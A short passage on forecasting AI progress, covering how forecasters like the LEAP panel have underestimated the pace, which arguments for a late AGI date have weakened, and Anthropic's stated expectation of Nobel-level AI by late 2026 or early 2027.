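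Correcting today's forecasts for past errors may also count the same evidence twice, because forecasters have seen the results too. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's members raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. But their time-horizon forecasts show that they were still underestimating the pace in spring, so for questions about next year's test scores, it seems reasonable to expect more than such a panel's median. For AGI, the case for an earlier date is strongest where a late one rested on a claim that has since failed. For example, someone who didn't expect AGI until 2060 because language models could never do original mathematics needs another reason to keep that date. Arguments for a late date are weakened much less if they rest on AI's inability to learn a job over several months or on the clumsiness of robots.

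An important forecast of something like AGI can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identified no other AI company with an official date and was sceptical of this one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved his own estimate later. If such a system appears in early 2028, the forecast will be scored as wrong, although it will have been off by about a year, compared with more than twenty years for a forecast of 2050.
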